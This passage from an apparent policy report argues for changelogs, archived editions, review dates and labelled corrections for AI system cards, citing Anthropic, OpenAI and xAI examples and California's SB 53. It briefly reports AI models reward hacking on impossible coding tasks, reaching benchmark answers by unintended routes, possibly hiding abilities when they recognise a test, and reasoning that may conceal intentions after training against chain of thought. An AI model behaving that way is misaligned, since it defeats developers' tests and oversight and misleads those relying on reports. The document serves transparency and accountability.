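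A redline is much less helpful when a developer reorganises a long report. Software may show entire chapters as deleted and reinserted, and readers could miss a changed threshold among hundreds of moved paragraphs. Anthropic didn't publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. A list of changes would have helped most there, because someone has to match the old commitments with the new ones, and the company's staff can do this more easily than outsiders.

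### Should developers have to publish the list?

Writing a changelog should take little extra work. The people who revise a system card should already know which findings they changed. A list of all 86 changes in Anthropic's revision, at 40 words each, would run to 3,440 words, about a quarter of the length of the account the company published.

A better objection is that the developer decides which changes are material. A company could hide a weakening by leaving it off the list of material changes, then later claim that it had considered the edit trivial. If the company published only the list, readers would have to trust it. If it also publishes a redline, anyone can search that for changes the list omits, and a regulator can ask about them.

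Another possible drawback is that developers will revise less. A public list headed "findings weakened" makes an easy news story, so a cautious company might leave an outdated claim in place to avoid the headline. This risk is greatest where revision is voluntary. Update triggers reduce it, because a company that is obliged to revise can't avoid the list by doing nothing. Regulators should also make clear that the list records changes and that appearing on it isn't an admission of fault.

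The requirement seems worthwhile, mainly because it takes little work and people can check the result. For a safety report, the list of changes should cover any change to a result, a conclusion about risk, the tested snapshot, the test method, the safeguards or a stated limitation, and give the old and new values. "Direction" needs a different meaning from the one in Zhu's study because safety reports contain findings rather than promises. Here, the developer would state whether each change makes the model look more dangerous, less dangerous or neither. OpenAI's HealthBench entry would then need only one more line to be complete.

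Developers could withhold a detail that would help attackers, but they should still list the change and state that they have withheld something. Otherwise, the most security-sensitive parts of a report, which are often the most important, could change without any public record.

### One address, many editions

Developers can keep a report current and preserve a permanent record by using one stable address that always shows the current text and keeping every earlier edition available at its own address. New customers would normally follow the stable address, and a researcher or regulator would cite the numbered edition.

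Each edition should have a file hash, so that someone who saved a copy could confirm years later that it was the text the developer had published. The hash should come from a fixed file such as a PDF, because web pages change for unimportant reasons. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' documents, recorded a new hash for OpenAI's GPT-5 card page in early September after OpenAI updated links to other material, even though the safety assessment hadn't changed.

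The developer should post the hash next to the file and also send it to a regulator or an independent archive on the day of publication, because a developer that secretly replaced the file could replace the posted hash too. Sending the hash reveals nothing about the file's contents and takes almost no work.

The archive also needs a copy of the file, because a hash can't restore a missing document. For example, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four editions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer on the site that hosts it, so readers can't check the changes Anthropic lists. For 14 of the files in the study, Zhu had to rely on the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. A legal record shouldn't depend on whether an outside organisation happened to save a copy.

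Every edition should stay public unless it contains details that would help someone carry out an attack, in which case the developer should be able to replace the public file with a redacted copy. The developer would record the redaction and its date in the changelog, give the redacted file its own hash and leave the full text with the regulator.

When old editions stay available, it is more important to warn readers that they are out of date. A developer can put a notice at the top of each earlier edition's web page with a link to the current text, but it can't add the notice to copies already downloaded. OpenAI published its GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and added information about safeguards the next day, according to a notice that ConductAtlas recorded. People who had saved the first version would have had no reason to check for a new one so soon. Printing the stable address on the first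 page would at least show them where to check.

A printed date can warn readers even when they are offline. There are two useful kinds:

- **A review date** is the day by which the developer must either confirm the report or revise it.
- **An expiry date** is the day after which nobody should treat the findings as current unless the developer has renewed them.

For example, the Astra card could have had a review date of 3 March 2027, six months after publication, and an expiry date a month later. If OpenAI did nothing, the text would stay online as a record of what the company had found in 2026. Customers would know to ask for newer evidence, and if OpenAI was still selling the model, a regulator could treat it as having no current report.

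Different parts of a report should have different review dates. Results on hacking ability may need a review every three months, because elicitation methods keep improving. A description of how the developer collected its training data might stay accurate for as long as the model exists. A coverage date, by contrast, shows how recent the evidence is but not when readers should stop relying on it.

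Readers may assume that a report is reliable until its expiry date, but a serious incident could undermine it the week after publication, so update triggers would still have to apply before the expiry date. Developers could also renew old reports by changing the date without rechecking the contents. They should therefore record each renewal in the changelog with the name of the snapshot, the findings that staff rechecked and the tests they ran, and a note such as "Reviewed, no changes" would not be enough to extend the date.

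## Correcting, withdrawing and superseding findings

A single finding can turn out to be wrong or unreliable long before the report is due for review, and the right notice depends on the reason. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 97% of requests for help with cyberattacks. If the test records show 79% and someone swapped the digits, the developer can publish the correct figure the same day. If the software that graded the answers was faulty, nobody will know the correct figure until someone repeats the test.

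| What has happened | What the developer should publish | What readers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The number is wrong, but the test was sound | A correction with the old and new values | The new value |
| The test was invalid, because of a broken grader, leaked questions or a model that recognised the test | A withdrawal with the reason | Nothing, until a valid test replaces it |
| Newer evidence has overtaken a sound finding | A notice that the finding is superseded, with a link to the new evidence | The old finding, as a record of what the developer knew at the time |
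| The developer has retired the model | An archive label with the retirement date on each platform | All the findings that still stood, for anyone still running the model |

Withdrawing the 97% figure wouldn't mean that the model refuses fewer requests, because a broken grader can err in either direction. Leaked test questions usually make a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do.

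Using the wrong label would mislead readers. If a developer called an invalid test "superseded", readers would assume the result had once been sound. If Anthropic had marked its report on Claude 3 Haiku "withdrawn" when it retired the model, customers still using the model through Amazon might have discarded findings that still applied. Errors in a retired model's report are also worth correcting, because developers use old scores as a baseline for new models.

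### An analogy from scholarly publishing

Few proposals cover withdrawing findings from AI safety reports. The EU Code's duty to update inaccurate assessments comes closest, but the Code has no separate notices for corrected, withdrawn and superseded findings. The triggers Abraham and Bucknall propose wouldn't apply to a result that was wrong from the start.

Academic journals have had a similar problem. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, recommends a correction when a small part of a reliable article is wrong and a retraction when the findings are unreliable. Editors can publish an "expression of concern" while the evidence is inconclusive. A retracted article normally stays online, clearly marked and linked to a notice explaining why it was retracted. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American standards body, recommends putting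 the word "retracted" in the article's title and in the data that other websites use to list it.

The analogy with journal retraction fails in two ways. A journal's editor can retract an article against its authors' wishes, while an AI developer is both author and publisher. Journals also usually retract whole articles. Withdrawing a 200-page system card because of one faulty test would discard a lot of good evidence, so developers should withdraw individual findings.

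### Corrections in published cards

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August 2025, describes a test with thousands of harmful requests in six languages. Grok 4's answer rate, the share of those requests it helped with, was 0.00. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives the same result for Grok 4 Fast.

xAI had run only the English prompts. It disclosed this on 17 November in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), where it reported results for all six languages. Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. If the languages had equal shares and the model refused every English request, 7% overall would mean that it answered about 8% of the requests in the other languages.

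xAI warned that the new results were not directly comparable with the old ones, but it gave no multilingual figures for the older models. Readers can't tell whether Grok 4.1 was more willing to help criminals or whether Grok 4 would have done equally badly in Arabic. It is also unclear whether xAI added a notice to the two older cards. Customers who still used Grok 4 would have needed one, since they had little reason to read the card for Grok 4.1.

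Anthropic usually lists corrections on the second page of the card they affect. In March 2026 it revised scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, after better software detected more cases in which the models had reached answers in unintended ways. It handled these cases in two ways:

- **Single-agent results.** Anthropic marked the affected answers wrong without repeating the questions. Sonnet lost nine answers and fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.
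- **Multi-agent results.** Anthropic blocked the leaked material and repeated 11 questions for each model. Opus still got eight right and Sonnet five.

When the test measures a dangerous ability, repeating the questions is better than marking every suspect answer wrong. Marking them all wrong will probably understate what the model can do, as the eight correct answers from Opus suggest. If the developer can't identify the affected questions, it should withdraw the whole result.

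Anthropic also lists serious corrections next to trivial ones. The changelog for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a change from "of of" to "of" and a correction about training on ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Anthropic had wrongly reported that it trained the model only on the public training questions, when it had also trained on the public test questions. It replaced a chart of public test scores with scores from a set it hadn't trained on.

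Other developers explain less. SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a changelog entry for "corrected" results on four tests, including a hacking test and a test of the model's honesty. The entry doesn't give the old scores or the reasons for the corrections.

| Correction | Where readers find it | Old and new values in the notice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, harmful requests to Grok 4 | The card for a later model | No | The test covered only English |
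| Anthropic, BrowseComp | Page 2 of each corrected card | Yes | Better detection of unintended solutions |
| SpaceXAI, four tests of Grok 4.6 | The changelog in the revised card | No | None |
| OpenAI, HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra | The changelog in the revised card | No | A misconfigured test |

Even Anthropic's notices don't reach everyone. An earlier edition of the Opus 4.6 card has its own web address, and its changelog ends on 10 February, so it omits the BrowseComp correction. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 card, revised on the day of that correction, links to a superseded edition of the Opus card.

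### When several conclusions rest on one test

Correcting a number in a report doesn't correct the sentences that depend on it. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a test of reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Anthropic gave the models impossible programming tasks and measured how often they cheated, with and without an instruction not to.

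In September 2025 Anthropic corrected the cheating rates with the instruction, from 5% to 19% for Opus 4 and from 10% to 7% for Sonnet 4. A footnote clearly gives the old and new values. But the caption under the table still contains claims that fit only the old numbers:

| Claim left in the caption | What the corrected table shows |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 performed best with the instruction | Sonnet 4 did, with 7% against 19% |
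| Opus 4 may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4 | The evidence now points the other way |
| The instruction cut cheating more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4 | It cut cheating from 51% to 19%, or 2.7-fold, for Opus 4 and from 51% to 7%, or 7.3-fold, for Sonnet 4 |
| Both models were large improvements on Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Still true, since that model cheated 80% of the time despite the instruction |

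A developer that withdraws a test has even more to check, because it has no new number to compare with its old conclusions. Suppose a model scores 18% on a hacking test, and the developer later finds that the grader rejected working attacks if their output was in the wrong format. Three conclusions in the report used that test:

| Conclusion | Remaining evidence | New status |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't break into a well-defended company network without help | Outside experts spent two weeks trying to make it do so and checked the results by hand | Stands on other evidence |
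| The model is below the 30% level of concern | A smaller test with a different grader | Weakened |
| A web browser barely improves the model's hacking | None, because the developer compared 17% without a browser and 18% with one on the faulty test | Unsupported |

The developer should say how much weaker a "weakened" conclusion has become. Suppose reviewers initially gave a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the model was above the level of concern. They judged the large test's result six times as likely if the model was below that level as if it was above, and the small test's result four times as likely. If the tests were independent, the two results lowered the odds to 1 to 96, or a chance of about 1%. Without the large test, the odds are 1 to 16, or about 6%. A developer whose policy required 95% confidence that the model was below the level would no longer meet that requirement.

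If the developer only deleted the 18%, all three conclusions would stay in the report, and readers would be less likely to notice that one of them had no support. The developer may also have acted on that conclusion, for example by monitoring browser sessions less closely, and would need to reconsider that decision. It should then check whether its overall risk rating still holds.

To do this reliably, developers need a record of which evidence supports each conclusion. Software can use the record to find every conclusion that depends on a withdrawn test, but a person should decide each conclusion's new status and must check whether the remaining evidence has the same fault. If the outside experts had used the broken grader, their result would have to be withdrawn too.

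An error in one report can also affect findings in others. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training rewards in about 8% of training episodes. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that looks good but no longer reveals its intentions. Anthropic disclosed the error in a risk report on Mythos Preview, but the same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This weakens any findings about those two models that rely on their written reasoning, although Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's case for low risk didn't depend much on such evidence.

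### Who needs to be told

The developer should tell regulators about every correction that affects a conclusion about risk. It should also notify customers who use the affected snapshot and companies that host it, since a host's customers may never visit the developer's website. Minor errors need only a changelog entry, because people who got an email about every misprint would soon ignore the emails.

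Outside evaluators who relied on a finding need to know when it changes. When Anthropic prepared changes to its February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) published an updated review next to the original, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see both its first conclusions and what changed. It promised another update if Anthropic's final text materially affected METR's opinions.

The developer must also check its later reports for corrections to earlier ones. Anthropic published the correct cheating rates for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 5 August 2025, in its addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, but did not correct the original card until 2 September. For 28 days, customers could find the correct figures only in a document about a different model. A good rule would require the developer to mark the original report on the same day it publishes a correction elsewhere.

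### How long to keep old texts

The EU Code requires signatories to keep documentation of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after they place a model on the market. This preserves evidence that the AI Office can request, but doesn't require signatories to keep old reports online.

It would be safer to count the ten years from the model's release, its retirement or the last change to its report, whichever came latest. If the period always started at release, and a company released a model in January 2027 and withdrew a finding in December 2035, the ten years would end only 13 months after the withdrawal. People can keep using open-weight models indefinitely, so developers should keep the reports on them indefinitely too, since storing a few files costs almost nothing.

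SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only the unredacted text of documents that developers redact. The law doesn't set a period for keeping superseded public editions available.

### Leaving a known error in place

SB 53 prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. An amendment exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

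The exemption should protect a developer that publishes an honest mistake. It is much less clear whether it still protects a developer that discovers the mistake and leaves the report unchanged. The Attorney General could argue that a developer keeps making a statement for as long as it displays it as current, and that doing so stopped being reasonable once the developer learned the truth. The developer could reply that it made the statement once, in good faith, on the day of publication. The law prohibits making a false statement but does not explicitly require anyone to correct one.

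A company that discovered the error and then repeated the figure in a new system card would have a much weaker defence. Even then, the error would have to be material and concern catastrophic risk. A false claim that a model refuses to help with biological weapons might qualify, but a wrong rate of cheating on programming tasks probably wouldn't.

Employees could reveal such errors. The law protects staff responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their company to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the disclosure rules. The protection doesn't cover contractors, who may also run tests and see the original results.

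Legislators could settle most of this uncertainty by requiring developers to correct a material error within a fixed period after confirming it, perhaps 15 business days. SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports of critical safety incidents when they learn more. Legislators could add a similar provision for transparency reports that makes amendment compulsory.

### Whether visible corrections punish candour

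Developers have some reason to fear that disclosing errors will bring bad publicity, which a rival that never looked for such errors would avoid. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in its contractor safeguards, The Next Web put "133 million contractor chats" and "bioweapon filters off" in its headline. Redwood Research thanked Anthropic for reporting the training error and encouraged it to keep doing so, but accused the company of inadequate processes in the article's title.

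The fear is reasonable, but silent corrections shift the harm to people who rely on the report. A hospital that chose a model because of its reported refusal rate can't reconsider if the developer corrects the number without notice, and a regulator can't ask whether the same fault affected other tests. Developers leave out most of this harm when they weigh whether to announce a correction.

Companies can have a strong incentive to hide errors. Suppose a visible correction costs a company $1 million in lost business, and being caught hiding the error costs $5 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding the error costs only $500,000 on average. The penalty and lost business from being caught would have to exceed $10 million in total before correcting the error became cheaper. Independent archives would raise the chance of discovery, so regulators could rely less on very large fines.

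Regulators can also encourage honesty by treating promptly corrected errors as leniently as promptly raised risk estimates. Journalists and the compilers of safety rankings shouldn't treat a long list of corrections as proof of poor testing, because a developer that rechecks its work will find more mistakes than one that doesn't. It would be fairer to judge a developer by how serious its errors were, how long it took to correct them after discovering them, and whether it fixed the conclusions as well as the numbers.
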